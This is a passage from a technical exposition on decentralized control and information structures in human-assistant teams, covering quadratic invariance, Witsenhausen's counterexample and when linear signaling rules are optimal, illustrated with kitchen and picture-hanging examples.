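Full sharing requires a perfect channel. Yüksel notes that no practical channel can transmit an arbitrary real number without error in finite time. A preference from a short list is much easier to send, since one bit is enough to choose between soup and salad, and ten bits can distinguish 1,024 dishes. In an assistance game, the human must also be able to state her preference, which is the harder requirement to meet.

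She also has to state it in time. *A Simple Condition for the Convexity of Optimal Control over Networks* (Rotkowitz, Cogill and Lall, 2005) studies linked systems, each with its own controller. The effects of an action take time to reach other systems, as do messages between controllers. Finding the best linear controllers is a convex problem if a message between any two systems arrives before the effects do. The proof assumes that no message would arrive sooner by going through a third controller. *Decentralized Control Subject to Communication and Propagation Delays* (Rotkowitz and Lall, 2004) gives the example of aircraft flying in formation. The disturbance from one aircraft reaches its neighbors at roughly the speed of sound, while its radio messages can travel much faster.

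How long a team can wait to share information depends on how long one member's actions take to affect another. In an example from Ho and Chu, three systems form a chain, and an action takes one step to reach the next system. The first controller can wait two steps for information from the third, because the third's actions take that long to reach it. In the kitchen, the cook would have to tell the robot that she wants soup before it sees her first chop or pause. Even a fast channel wouldn't satisfy the condition if it carried only commands, such as "pass the knife", because the robot still wouldn't know why she gave them.

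### A test for linear controllers

Rotkowitz and Lall developed a more general test, called quadratic invariance, in *A Characterization of Convex Problems in Decentralized Control* (2006). The controllers' linear rules form a matrix *K*, with a row for each action and a column for each measurement. An entry must be zero if the controller choosing that action doesn't receive that measurement. A second matrix *G* describes how actions change measurements. The set of permitted *K* is quadratically invariant if *KGK* is also permitted for every permitted *K*.

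From right to left, the product follows a measurement to the action it prompts, then to that action's effect on another measurement, and finally to the action that this measurement prompts. Suppose Ana's release changes Ben's gauge but his doesn't change hers. If each of them sees only their own gauge,

- *K* has Ana's weight *k*<sub>A</sub> and Ben's weight *k*<sub>B</sub> on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere;
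- *G* has an entry *g* for the effect of Ana's action on Ben's gauge;
- *KGK* has the entry *k*<sub>B</sub>*gk*<sub>A</sub> in Ben's row and Ana's column, where *K* must be zero.

The test fails because Ana's reading influences Ben's action through the water, although he isn't supposed to have that reading. If he receives her reading, that entry of *K* no longer has to be zero and the test succeeds. An assistance game with linear rules, where the human measures θ and the assistant measures her action, fails the test for the same reason.

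When the test succeeds, a change of variables makes the search for the best linear controller a convex problem. The new variables, called Youla parameters, describe how the whole system responds once the controllers are running. Lessard and Lall (2016), in *Convexity of Decentralized Controller Synthesis*, proved the converse: the permitted set is convex in those variables only if it is quadratically invariant. But passing the test doesn't guarantee that the best linear controller is the best of all controllers, as Ho and Chu's theorem does under stronger assumptions.

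If the test fails, engineers can look for a similar set of rules that passes. Rotkowitz and Martins (2011) study this problem in *On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint*. Ana and Ben can change the set in two ways. If Ana gives Ben her reading, the set grows, and the best cost then shows how much they could hope to gain from sharing. If one of them ignores their gauge, the set shrinks, and they can use the resulting rules immediately. In an assistance game, shrinking the set means that the human acts without regard to θ or that the assistant ignores her. Either restriction makes the problem convex by eliminating the signaling, so the human and assistant may miss a much better joint policy.

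### Information the other party doesn't need

Ben doesn't always need Ana's reading. Suppose her gauge shows his reading plus some extra error. Her reading then tells him nothing about the surplus that he doesn't already know, so she has no reason to signal it. Yüksel calls such structures stochastically nested. Whenever one person's action affects another's information, two conditions must hold:

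- Given what the affected person knows, the other's observations say nothing more about the state.
- The affected person knows which actions the other took.

Without the second condition, Ana might still want to signal what she is going to do. Yüksel proved that linear rules are optimal for linear-quadratic-Gaussian teams with such a structure, even when that structure is nonclassical.

This condition helps with only part of an assistance game. If the robot's camera shows the kitchen more clearly than the cook can see it, she does not need to tell the robot what she sees. But she knows θ exactly, so the condition holds for θ only if the robot's own information already determines every feature of θ that affects the payoff.

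Yüksel also shows that teams can share beliefs instead of raw observations. Different observations may lead to the same belief, so this never requires more communication and may require less. Sharing beliefs doesn't reduce the communication needed for θ itself if every preference is different, because a human who is certain of her preference has a different belief for each one.

### Hiding the preference in the last digits

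The human may be able to convey θ with almost no effect on performance if her actions are numbers that the assistant reads without error. Suppose a cook wants the oven at 180 degrees and has chosen recipe 42 out of 100. She sets the dial to 180.0042, and the robot reads the recipe from the last two digits. The temperature is off by 0.0042 degrees, which adds less than 0.00002 to the loss if the loss is the squared error.

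Aoki, Sandell and Athans, and Bismut used this trick for teams whose members see one another's actions but not their observations. As Yüksel explains, it can bring the team's cost as close as desired to the cost under full sharing, but even a tiny amount of noise can ruin it. An error of a thousandth of a degree in the robot's reading would be ten times the gap between neighboring recipes. The trick also needs bounded ranges and a cost that doesn't jump when an action changes slightly. The actions must have room for extra digits too, so a human who can only go left or right can't use it.

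It doesn't make the search for a code any easier. The cook and the robot still have to agree on which digits stand for which recipe, and they can still get stuck where she sends no signal and the robot looks for none. There may be no best code, because she could always disturb the temperature less by moving the recipe number to digits further to the right.

### Deciding what to share

If communication carries a penalty, the team must also decide what is worth sharing. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) study teams whose members choose both what to do and what to tell each other. Each team starts with some fixed sharing, and its members can share more if they accept a penalty.

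If the structure is nonclassical under the fixed sharing, finding a nearly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, even when the team's joint observations are informative. Extra messages could change the structure into an easier one, but the penalty for sending them may outweigh the benefit. An ordinary assistance game starts out nonclassical unless the human shares θ, so the hardness result applies to it.

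A partially nested start isn't sufficient either. Liu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if members may use private information to decide what to share, because the decision to speak then becomes a signal. If the cook speaks up only when she wants soup, the robot has to know that her silence means salad. They avoid this by letting the decision depend only on common information, meaning what everyone knows at that moment. For example, the cook and the robot could agree that she will name the dish whenever the robot's belief, which both can calculate, is between 30 and 70 percent. The robot can then predict when she will speak, so only her answer conveys private information. However, she can't save messages by speaking only when the robot is wrong.

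Sharing can also create a broken link. Suppose the cook taps the counter, which has no effect on the food, and the robot can't hear it. The tap affects nobody's information, so partial nestedness doesn't require the robot to know why she did it. Once she can share her taps, she can use them to signal θ. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude such actions from what members can use or share later. They also require the other members' combined observations to be able to distinguish different beliefs about the state, so that no one's influence goes unnoticed until a message reveals it. They prove hardness results for problems that lack either condition.

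*Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) gives similar conditions for linear-quadratic-Gaussian teams with a sharing schedule fixed in advance. When the conditions hold, extra sharing preserves partial nestedness and the optimal rules are linear. The team can compute these rules step by step from a set of matrix equations, which helps because the equivalent convex problem may be too large to solve directly. When one of the conditions fails, the optimal rules may be nonlinear. In one of the paper's examples, sharing an action that has no effect on the system leaves the team with no optimal policy.

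For teams with finitely many states and actions, Liu and colleagues give algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Each step requires solving a static team problem, which is NP-hard in general, so the guarantee holds only when those problems are easy.

Tests of the algorithms used two small benchmarks, with 20 random seeds each. Team members always shared their information after one step, and could share it sooner for a penalty to their score. In one benchmark, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Over ten steps, they scored 3.31 without early sharing. With early sharing, they scored 3.37 after penalties of 0.1 per shared item, and 3.69 after penalties of 0.01. With complete sharing and no penalty, they scored 3.87.

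On the other benchmark, a three-by-three grid, messages that carried a small penalty raised the ten-step score from 0.73 to 1.03, but sharing all information lowered it to 0.15. A team can always ignore extra information, so receiving more can't lower its best possible score. The drop must come from the learning algorithm, which evidently had trouble finding a good policy with so much information.

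### Sharing only part of a preference

Ho and Chu's theorem applies once the assistant knows what the human knew, including θ. But telling the assistant θ assumes away the problem that makes an assistance game interesting. The theorem is still useful for finding out which information matters. A person can often share what she sees of the world through a camera or a common screen, and the team then needs a code only for θ.

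She may also be able to share a hint about θ. In the left/right game, a hint that both parties see has the same effect as making one preference more common from the start, so it gives them a reason to choose the same code.

| Probability of the likelier preference | Silence | "Right means the less likely one" | "Right means the likelier one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
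| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

A silent pair loses 0.3 compared with the best code when there is no hint, but only 0.03 when the hint is 95 percent reliable. The problem is still nonconvex with the hint, and a pair that has settled on the worse code loses more than it would without one, because the human usually has to go right. If only the assistant sees the hint, the human no longer knows everything the assistant knows, and the link from the assistant's actions to the human also breaks.

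Alternatively, she can state one part of her preference exactly. The earlier case of ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses had 10<sup>20</sup> joint policies. If she first announces which of two groups of five her preference belongs to, the pair can plan separately for each group, with 10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>15</sup> joint policies per group. This reduces the total by a factor of 50,000, but the assistant still has to learn from her actions which of the five preferences she has.

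## Witsenhausen's counterexample: a small problem with many local optima

Difficulties like those in the left/right game can also arise when the actions are continuous. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem in which the actions are real numbers, the cost is quadratic and all the uncertainty is Gaussian. It fails only one condition of Ho and Chu's theorem, partial nestedness, because the second party doesn't know what the first one knew. Witsenhausen showed that the best rules can be far from linear, and nobody has yet found them exactly.

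### Hanging two pictures

Suppose a person hangs a picture on one wall and an assistant hangs a matching one on the opposite wall. All heights are in centimeters above or below the usual height.

1. The person's preferred height is *x*<sub>0</sub>, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ².
2. She hangs her picture at *x*<sub>1</sub>, at a cost of *k*²(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>)².
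3. The assistant's camera shows *y* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *v*, where the error *v* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. The assistant hangs its picture at *u*, and a mismatch costs (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *u*)².

The pair wants to minimize

*J* = E[*k*²(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>)² + (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *u*)²].

So *x*<sub>0</sub> is the action the human would prefer, *x*<sub>1</sub> is the action she takes, and the assistant must match *x*<sub>1</sub>. In Witsenhausen's original version, a second controller tries to cancel whatever the first leaves of a system's state, which leads to the same formula. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (Ajorlou and Jadbabaie, 2016) describes the problem similarly, with a leader who wants to stay close to a private target and to be matched by a follower who sees her action through noise.

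Researchers usually study the case σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2. The preferred height is then typically about 5 cm from the usual one, and the camera is off by about 1 cm. A mismatch is penalized 25 times as heavily as an equally large departure from the person's preference.

Whatever rule she uses, the assistant does best by hanging its picture at the average of *x*<sub>1</sub> given its reading. The pair therefore only has to find her rule, a single function from *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>1</sub>.

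### Linear rules achieve almost nothing

If she multiplies her preferred height by a fixed number *t*, her picture's height is Gaussian with variance *t*²σ², and the cost is

*k*²σ²(1 − *t*)² + *t*²σ² / (*t*²σ² + 1).

| Her rule | Cost of departing from her preference | Cost of mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred height (*t* = 1) | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Usual height (*t* = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
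| *t* = 0.958 | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.96 |
| *t* = 0.042 | 0.9183 | 0.0417 | 0.96 |

The last two rows are the best linear rules, which tie. In one she does almost exactly what she prefers, and in the other she does almost the same thing every time, so the assistant hardly needs its camera. Zhu and Başar prove that this tie occurs whenever *k*σ = 1 and *k* is below 1/2, and that both rules then have a cost of 1 − *k*². Either rule lowers the cost by only 0.16 percent compared with ignoring the assistant.

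The tie also shows that the problem isn't convex. In each solution, she multiplies her preference by a number and the assistant multiplies its reading by the same number. Averaging the two solutions gives a pair in which both multiply by 0.5, with a cost of 2.06. Even if the assistant then adapts to her new rule, the cost is 1.11, which is worse than doing nothing.

### Why rounding works

Now suppose she hangs the picture at +4 if she prefers it above the usual height and at −4 if she prefers it below. The assistant checks whether its reading is positive or negative and hangs its own picture at +4 or −4 to match.

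The average of (|*x*<sub>0</sub>| − 4)² is about 9.08, so departing from her preference adds 0.04 × 9.08, or about 0.363, to the cost. The assistant chooses the wrong height only if the camera's error exceeds 4 cm in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in 100,000. The height is then off by 8 cm, so misreadings add about 64 × 0.00003, or 0.002. Zhu and Başar use a simple bound on the tail of the bell curve to confirm that the total is below 0.3742, less than 40 percent of the best linear cost. Witsenhausen's rule rounded to ±5, for a cost of about 0.404, and the best pair of levels has a cost of about 0.365.

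A linear rule shrinks all differences between heights by the same factor. The camera can't resolve differences of a centimeter or two, but a linear rule can remove them only by removing the large differences as well, which takes her far from her preference. Rounding removes only the small differences. She typically moves the picture by about 3 cm, which matters little when *k* is 0.2, and the possible heights end up much farther apart than the camera's error.

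Using more levels lets her stay closer to her preference. If the levels are *D* cm apart, the distance from her preference to the nearest one is spread roughly evenly between 0 and *D*/2, so the average penalty for rounding is about *k*²*D*²/12. The assistant chooses a neighboring level whenever the camera's error exceeds *D*/2, and then it is off by *D*.

| Distance between levels | Cost of rounding | Cost of misreading | Total |
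|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 7 cm | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 10 cm | 0.33 | almost 0 | 0.33 |

Numerical searches find a similar spacing. The best rule in *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) has seven levels, at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8, and a cost of 0.1712. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) also reports seven levels and the same cost.

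### A staircase with sloping steps

In *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) made no assumption about the shape of either rule and reached a cost of 0.16692462. Departing from the preference accounts for 0.1348 of this, and mismatches for 0.0321. Their best rule is a staircase with four steps on each side of zero, each sloping gently upward. Later searches have lowered the cost slightly. In *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems*, Tseng (2019) credits the best known results to a local search that Tseng and Tang published in 2017. Tseng's newer solver runs 30 times faster.

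The slope follows from the human's incentives. Suppose the assistant will hang its picture at some level *c* as long as hers is near *c*. She then minimizes *k*²(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>)² + (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *c*)², which gives

*x*<sub>1</sub> = (*k*²*x*<sub>0</sub> + *c*) / (*k*² + 1).

With *k* = 0.2, this puts her picture about 4 percent of the way from the level to her preferred height. Such a small shift hardly affects what the assistant sees, and it slightly reduces her penalty for rounding.

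If she cares more about her own preference, the slope is steeper. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, study rules at the other extreme, in which she moves the picture by one of a few fixed distances. The picture's final height then rises one for one with her preferred height within each step. Zhao and colleagues see the gently sloping staircase as a compromise between these rules, which require little movement, and flat steps, which are easy to read.

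### Many staircases, and a way to miss them all

Kron and colleagues improved one rule at a time. Their program found the best *x*<sub>1</sub> for each *x*<sub>0</sub> with the assistant's rule fixed, and set the assistant's response to the average of *x*<sub>1</sub> given the reading with the human's rule fixed. Neither step can raise the cost, so the process converges, though possibly to a local optimum.

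To reduce that risk, they first solved an easier problem with *k* = 3, in which the human should stay close to her preference whatever the assistant does. They then lowered *k* in stages to 0.2, starting each stage from the previous solution. Steps appeared when *k* was between 0.4 and 0.6. The search ended with seven or eight steps, and occasionally six, depending on the random samples that represented *x*<sub>0</sub>. The costs of the three staircases differ by less than 0.02 percent.

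These staircases work almost equally well when both parties use the same one, but the pair can lose a great deal if they use different ones. Suppose levels are 6.5 cm apart. A person who uses seven levels hangs her picture at 0, ±6.5, ±13 or ±19.5 cm. An assistant that assumes eight levels expects ±3.25, ±9.75 and so on. Each of her heights lies halfway between two that the assistant expects, so its guess is off by at least 3.25 cm, which adds more than 10 to the cost. She would do far better to hang the picture where she likes and have the assistant assume no code.

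Improving one rule at a time can also miss every staircase. If the assistant multiplies its reading by *b*, her best response is

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *k*²*x*<sub>0</sub> / (*k*² + (1 − *b*)²),

which is linear. If her rule is linear, the assistant's best response is linear too. A pair that starts with linear rules, computes exactly and changes one rule at a time will therefore never leave them. The search by Kron and colleagues also started with a linear rule, because the assistant initially always chose 0. But their program allowed only heights on a grid, which made her rule slightly uneven from the start, and this unevenness evidently grew into steps.

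In 2016, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie proved that staircases are local optima when *k*σ is close to 1 and σ is at least 300. Earlier evidence was numerical. They found a local optimum for every odd number of steps from 51 up, as long as the steps remain wide enough for the follower to distinguish them. No small change to the rules lowers the cost, even if both rules change at once. The slopes are close to *k*²/(1 + *k*²), as in the calculation above. Ajorlou and Jadbabaie expect the result to hold for much smaller σ, but a proof would need tighter estimates.

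### Where convexity is lost

For any fixed *x*<sub>0</sub>, the cost *k*²(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>)² + (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *u*)² is a convex function of the two actions. The difficulty arises because the reading depends on *x*<sub>1</sub>. Witsenhausen's conversion to a static team, known as the static reduction, makes this visible. It treats *y* as pure noise and multiplies the cost of each outcome by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the reading given her actual height, divided by its density if her picture were at 0. For Gaussian noise with variance 1, the cost becomes

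*J* = E[ (*k*²(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>)² + (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *u*)²) × exp(*x*<sub>1</sub>*y* − *x*<sub>1</sub>²/2) ].

The team is now static, but the exponential factor means the expression inside the expectation is no longer convex. For example, when *x*<sub>0</sub>, *y* and *u* are all 0 and *k* is 0.2, the expression is 1.04 *x*<sub>1</sub>² exp(−*x*<sub>1</sub>²/2).

| Her picture's height *x*<sub>1</sub> | Cost before weighting | Likelihood ratio | Weighted cost |
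|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.16 | 0.135 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 16.64 | 0.0003 | 0.006 |

If the assistant read 0 for a picture at height 4, the mismatch would be bad, but that height almost never produces a reading of 0. The worst height is between 0 and 4, where the mismatch is already large and a reading of 0 is still fairly likely.

The same thing happens when she averages over all possible readings. Suppose the assistant always chooses +4 or −4, and she prefers a height of 0.5. The cost is about 0.49 if she hangs the picture at +4 and about 0.81 if she hangs it at −4. If she hangs it halfway between them, at 0, the assistant is certain to be off by 4 cm, and the cost is 16.

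The static form is still useful for computation. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* uses it to prove that a pair restricted to a grid of readings and actions can come as close to the optimum as desired if the grid is fine enough. This was the first proof that solving a simpler problem can yield a nearly optimal rule for Witsenhausen's problem. Computing time typically grows at least exponentially with the size of the grid, and the general discrete version is NP-complete.

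### How much worse linear rules can be

At σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2, the cost of the best linear rules is almost six times that of the best known staircase. Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai proved in 1999 that this ratio has no upper limit. As *k* shrinks and σ grows with *k*σ fixed at 1, the best linear cost, 1 − *k*², approaches 1. The cost of rounding, about *k*²*D*²/12, shrinks toward 0, even if the spacing *D* between levels slowly grows to make misreadings rarer.

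Since nobody knows the optimal cost, a good staircase might still be far from the best possible rule. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, limited how far. They derived a lower bound on the cost of any rule and proved that the cost of rounding to evenly spaced levels is within a constant factor of that bound for every *k* and σ. Numerical calculations put the factor at no more than 8.

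In one of their examples, *k* is 0.01 and σ is 500. The best linear rule has a cost of about 1. Rounding to levels 9.92 apart has a cost of 0.00089, less than a thousandth of the linear rule's. No rule can have a cost below 0.00032, so rounding is within a factor of three of the optimum.

### When linear rules are best

Linear rules do win if the human cares enough about her own preference. Lu and Li found the exact boundary in October 2026. For σ above 1/2, let *q* be the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

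σ²*q*(2 − *q*)(1 + *q*)² = 1.

The optimal rules are linear exactly when *k* is at least (2 − *q*)√(1 − *q*²). If σ is 1/2 or less, they are linear for every positive *k*.

| σ | Smallest *k* for which linear rules are optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | any positive *k* |
| 1 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.98 |
| very large | approaches 2 |

At σ = 5, a departure from her preference must be penalized almost four times as heavily as an equally large mismatch before linear rules are optimal. Even then, the optimal rule has her move the picture less than 0.04 percent of the way toward the usual height. At this σ, linear rules are therefore optimal only when it is hardly worth adjusting her action to help the assistant.

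Below the boundary, Lu and Li show that if her rule were nearly linear for extreme preferences, the pair could do better by assigning one distant height to every preference above some very high threshold. The assistant could recognize this signal because it would almost never see a reading near that height otherwise. Above the boundary, they prove that any departure from a linear rule increases the penalty for moving by more than it reduces the penalty for mismatches.

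By Lu and Li's formula, linear rules are optimal at σ² = 10 once *k* reaches about 1.95. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues, who had concluded from simulations at that variance that linear rules are not optimal for any value of *k*.

Just below the boundary, though, the advantage of nonlinear rules can be too small to find. Lu and Li searched numerically at 192 combinations of *k* and σ and improved on the best linear rule at 39 of the 106 points below the boundary and none of the 86 above it. At the other 67 points below the boundary, the gains may come only from very rare preferences.

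### No tame description

Lu and Li also proved that no optimal rule for the first party is "tame" below the boundary. In tame geometry, a function is tame if it belongs to a system in which every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials, exponentials and staircases with finitely many steps are all tame, but the sine function on the whole number line is not, because it crosses zero infinitely many times.

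A tame function can't keep changing direction forever, so if her rule were tame, the ratio *x*<sub>1</sub>/*x*<sub>0</sub> would approach a limit as her preference became more extreme. Lu and Li prove that under an optimal rule the ratio keeps oscillating, by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero. An optimal rule therefore can't be a polynomial, a finite staircase or a finite neural network made of standard units such as ReLUs or sigmoids.

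The theorem shows that no tame rule is exactly optimal, but it doesn't establish how much worse than optimal a tame rule must be. At σ = 5, her preferred height differs from the usual one by more than 25 cm less than once in a million times, so her rule for such cases hardly affects the average cost. An eight-step staircase may be extremely close to optimal even though an optimal rule has no simple formula.

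### A third party

An assistant may also have to pass information on, for instance to a second assistant. Zhu and Başar studied such chains in November 2026. In their three-party version, the first party changes *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>1</sub>. The second sees *x*<sub>1</sub> through noise and changes it to *x*<sub>2</sub>, which the third sees through noise and must match. The second party's action therefore has to respond to the first party's signal and send one to the third.

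They restricted the first two parties to linear rules, and even so found three local minima at σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2:

| | First party's effort | Second party's effort | Final mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel: the first party removes nearly all the variation | 0.909 | 0.0001 | 0.049 | 0.958 |
| Relay: the first two share the work | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.492 | 0.901 |
| Defer: both leave it to the third | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.953 | 0.958 |

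Relaying is best only when σ² is between about 21.88 and 28.21. Canceling is best below that range, and deferring is best above it. At each threshold, the best rules jump from one solution to another, so a team that slightly misjudges how much preferences vary could settle on a different division of labor. Relaying also stops being the best linear solution if the objective penalizes variation left after the first step even about 1 percent as heavily as the final mismatch.

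These are only the best linear rules. If the first party rounds to ±4 and the second does nothing, the third sees the same two levels as the assistant in the original problem, and the total is again about 0.365.

The cost falls to zero if each party also receives everything that earlier parties saw. The best known staircase's cost of 0.167 in the two-party problem is therefore due entirely to what the assistant doesn't know.

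### Differences from real assistance

The assistant in Witsenhausen's problem has to match the human's action rather than serve her underlying preference, so she can make its job trivial by hanging every picture at the usual height. A cook who always waits is just as predictable, but the robot still has to guess which dish she wants. This difference affects which codes are best. The mismatch cost (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *u*)² contains a product of the two actions, and Bansal and Başar proved that linear rules are optimal in a family of similar problems without such a product.

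Rounding also depends on preferences that lie on a line, so that an action near the preferred one is almost as good. It doesn't apply to a choice between soup and salad, which has no midpoint. Many preferences have several dimensions, as when the person also cares how far the picture is from the window. Grover and colleagues extend rounding to these cases with a lattice, a regular grid of points in several dimensions. In two dimensions, a hexagonal lattice works better than a square one because, for the same spacing between points, she has less far to move to reach one.

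The Gaussian assumption matters most for Lu and Li's results, which depend on arbitrarily extreme preferences. Their argument doesn't apply when the range of heights is bounded, as it is on a real wall.

Finally, each party in Witsenhausen's problem acts only once. In practice, a person who sees that the assistant has hung its picture too high can point this out or move the picture herself, and the assistant can use the correction next time.

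## How the payoff decides whether a simple signal is best

In Witsenhausen's problem, the assistant has to match what the human did, whereas most assistants have to give the human what she wants. If the payoff is changed to reward that instead, and each player's information stays the same, the best rules become linear and easy to calculate. A nonclassical information structure therefore isn't enough by itself to make a problem hard.

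### Serving the preference instead of matching the action

Keep the setup of the picture-hanging example, with θ for the human's preference, *v* for her action, *y* = *v* + *w* for the assistant's noisy reading and *u* for its response. As before, θ has variance σ² and the error *w* has variance 1. The pair wants to minimize the average of one of two costs:

- Matching: *k*²(*v* − θ)² + (*u* − *v*)²
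- Serving: *k*²(*v* − θ)² + (*u* − θ)²

The matching cost, when expanded, contains the term −2*uv*, a product of the two actions. The serving cost multiplies each action by θ but has no product of the two actions. Bansal and Başar proved in 1987 that linear rules are optimal for such Gaussian problems if the quadratic cost has no such product. In *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, Başar concludes that the difficulty comes from both the payoff and the information structure.

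Suppose a woman salts her own bowl of soup while a robot watches, and the robot then seasons the portions she will eat later in the week. The robot can judge only roughly how much salt she used. It should season the later portions to her taste, even if her own bowl came out wrong, so this is a serving problem. If they carry a table together instead, the robot has to lift its end as high as she lifts hers. Her preferred height matters for her back, but the table tilts only if the two ends differ, so this is a matching problem. Ajorlou and Jadbabaie suggest another matching problem, in which a leader tries to coordinate with a later generation that will receive a distorted version of the message.

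### Why no other rule does better

Başar's derivation fixes the power of the human's signal (its mean square, *P* = E[*v*²]) and finds the lowest possible value of each part of the cost.

1. Her own part is *k*²(*P* − 2E[*v*θ] + σ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[*v*θ] is at most σ√*P*, so this part is at least *k*²(√*P* − σ)². It is that low only if *v* is a fixed positive multiple of θ.
2. A reading with signal power *P* and noise variance 1 can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + *P*) bits. The assistant can't know more about θ than the reading tells it. To estimate θ with an average squared error of *D*, it needs at least ½ log₂(σ²/*D*) bits. *D* is therefore at least σ²/(1 + *P*).
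3. The rule *v* = (√*P*/σ)θ reaches both limits at once. The assistant's best estimate is then a multiple of its reading, with an average squared error of exactly σ²/(1 + *P*).

For any given power, then, no rule beats the linear one. The pair only has to choose the power, by minimizing

*k*²(√*P* − σ)² + σ²/(1 + *P*).

A search over all possible functions has become a search for one number. According to Başar, nobody knows another way to prove the result.

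The argument does not hold for matching, where the second part of the cost is the error in estimating *v*, not θ. The human can make *v* easy to estimate without conveying much about θ, so the limit in step 2 does not apply.

### The best human exaggerates

Let σ be 1 and *k* be 0.5, and let the human multiply her preference by *t*. The serving cost is

0.25(*t* − 1)² + 1/(1 + *t*²).

If she acts sincerely, with *t* = 1, her own part of the cost is zero and the assistant's error makes the total 0.50. The best multiplier is about 1.54, which adds 0.07 to her part but reduces the assistant's error to 0.30, for a total of 0.37. In the soup example, she should oversalt her bowl if she likes salt and undersalt it if she doesn't, so that her taste stands out from the robot's error in judging the amount.

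The assistant has to allow for this exaggeration by multiplying its reading by 0.457. An assistant that expects sincerity multiplies it by 0.5 and overestimates the strength of her preference by about 10 percent, which raises the total only from 0.370 to 0.376. The mistake is more serious when her own action matters less. With *k* = 0.2, she should multiply her preference by 2.36, and an assistant that expects sincerity overestimates it by 39 percent, which raises the total from 0.23 to 0.36. The opposite mistake, allowing for exaggeration when she is sincere, does less damage here and raises the total from 0.50 to 0.54.

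With *k* = 0.5, a pair can find the best rules by taking turns adjusting to each other. If the assistant first assumes the human is sincere, her best response is to multiply her preference by 1.5. After the assistant adapts, she multiplies it by 1.537, and then by 1.541. Her actions can't stay uninformative, because if the assistant ignores her, she does what she prefers, so the assistant can learn something about θ.

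This depends on what the payoff penalizes. If it penalized any action at all, by *k*²*v*², the human would do nothing when the AI ignored her, and her silence could persist. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2015) shows that such an uninformative equilibrium always exists in a class of games with noisy signals.

Linear rules can be optimal even when the problem isn't convex. When σ = 1 and *k* is below about 0.46, a reversed code is also person-by-person optimal. With *k* = 0.2, for example, the human can multiply her preference by −1.73 while the assistant flips the sign of its reading. Their loss is then 0.55, more than twice the minimum. Bansal and Başar's result gives the form of the best rules, but two parties who start with opposite conventions may fail to find them.

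### The same numbers with the other payoff

With σ = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the two payoffs call for opposite distortions.

| | Serving | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if she is sincere | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best multiplier for her preference | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| Cost with that multiplier | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Can a nonlinear rule do better? | No | Yes |

The sincere costs are equal because, when *v* = θ, matching her action is the same as serving her preference. In the matching case, she should understate her preference so that her action varies less. The last entry for matching follows from the boundary that Lu and Li found, although the improvement may be very small at these values.

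At the standard values for Witsenhausen's problem, σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2, rounding to ±4 brings the matching cost below 0.3742, while the best linear rules achieve only 0.96. If the assistant has to serve the human's preference θ instead, the same rounding rule has a cost of about 9.4, because the assistant learns only whether θ is positive or negative. The best possible serving cost is 0.66, which the human achieves by multiplying θ by 1.37.

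Linear rules can be optimal even when the payoff contains a product of the two actions. They are optimal for matching if *k* is large enough. They are also optimal in a game Başar describes, which has the matching payoff but puts the players in conflict. The second player still wants to match the first, but the first wants to be mismatched while staying close to θ. Each player has a unique best strategy, which is linear.

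### What the result requires

The first step of the derivation works for any distribution, but the limits in the second step depend on Gaussian distributions. In *On Zero Delay Source-Channel Coding*, Akyol, Viswanatha and colleagues (2013) studied a problem similar to the serving problem, except that the sender is penalized for the size of her signal instead of for departing from her preference. They proved that linear rules are optimal at more than one level of power only if both the preference and the noise are Gaussian. With other distributions, linear rules can still be optimal at one level, for instance when the preference and the noise have the same distribution and the signal has the same variance as both.

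Preferences often come in clusters, as when some people like mild food and others like it very hot. Akyol and colleagues computed the best rule for preferences that follow two bell curves, centered at −3 and +3. The rule was nearly straight within each cluster but far from straight overall. But linear rules can be nearly optimal even when the preference and noise aren't both exactly Gaussian. With a Gaussian preference and noise spread evenly over an interval, the best rules were highly nonlinear when the signal had about a quarter of the noise's power, and practically linear once it had about 3.7 times the noise's power.

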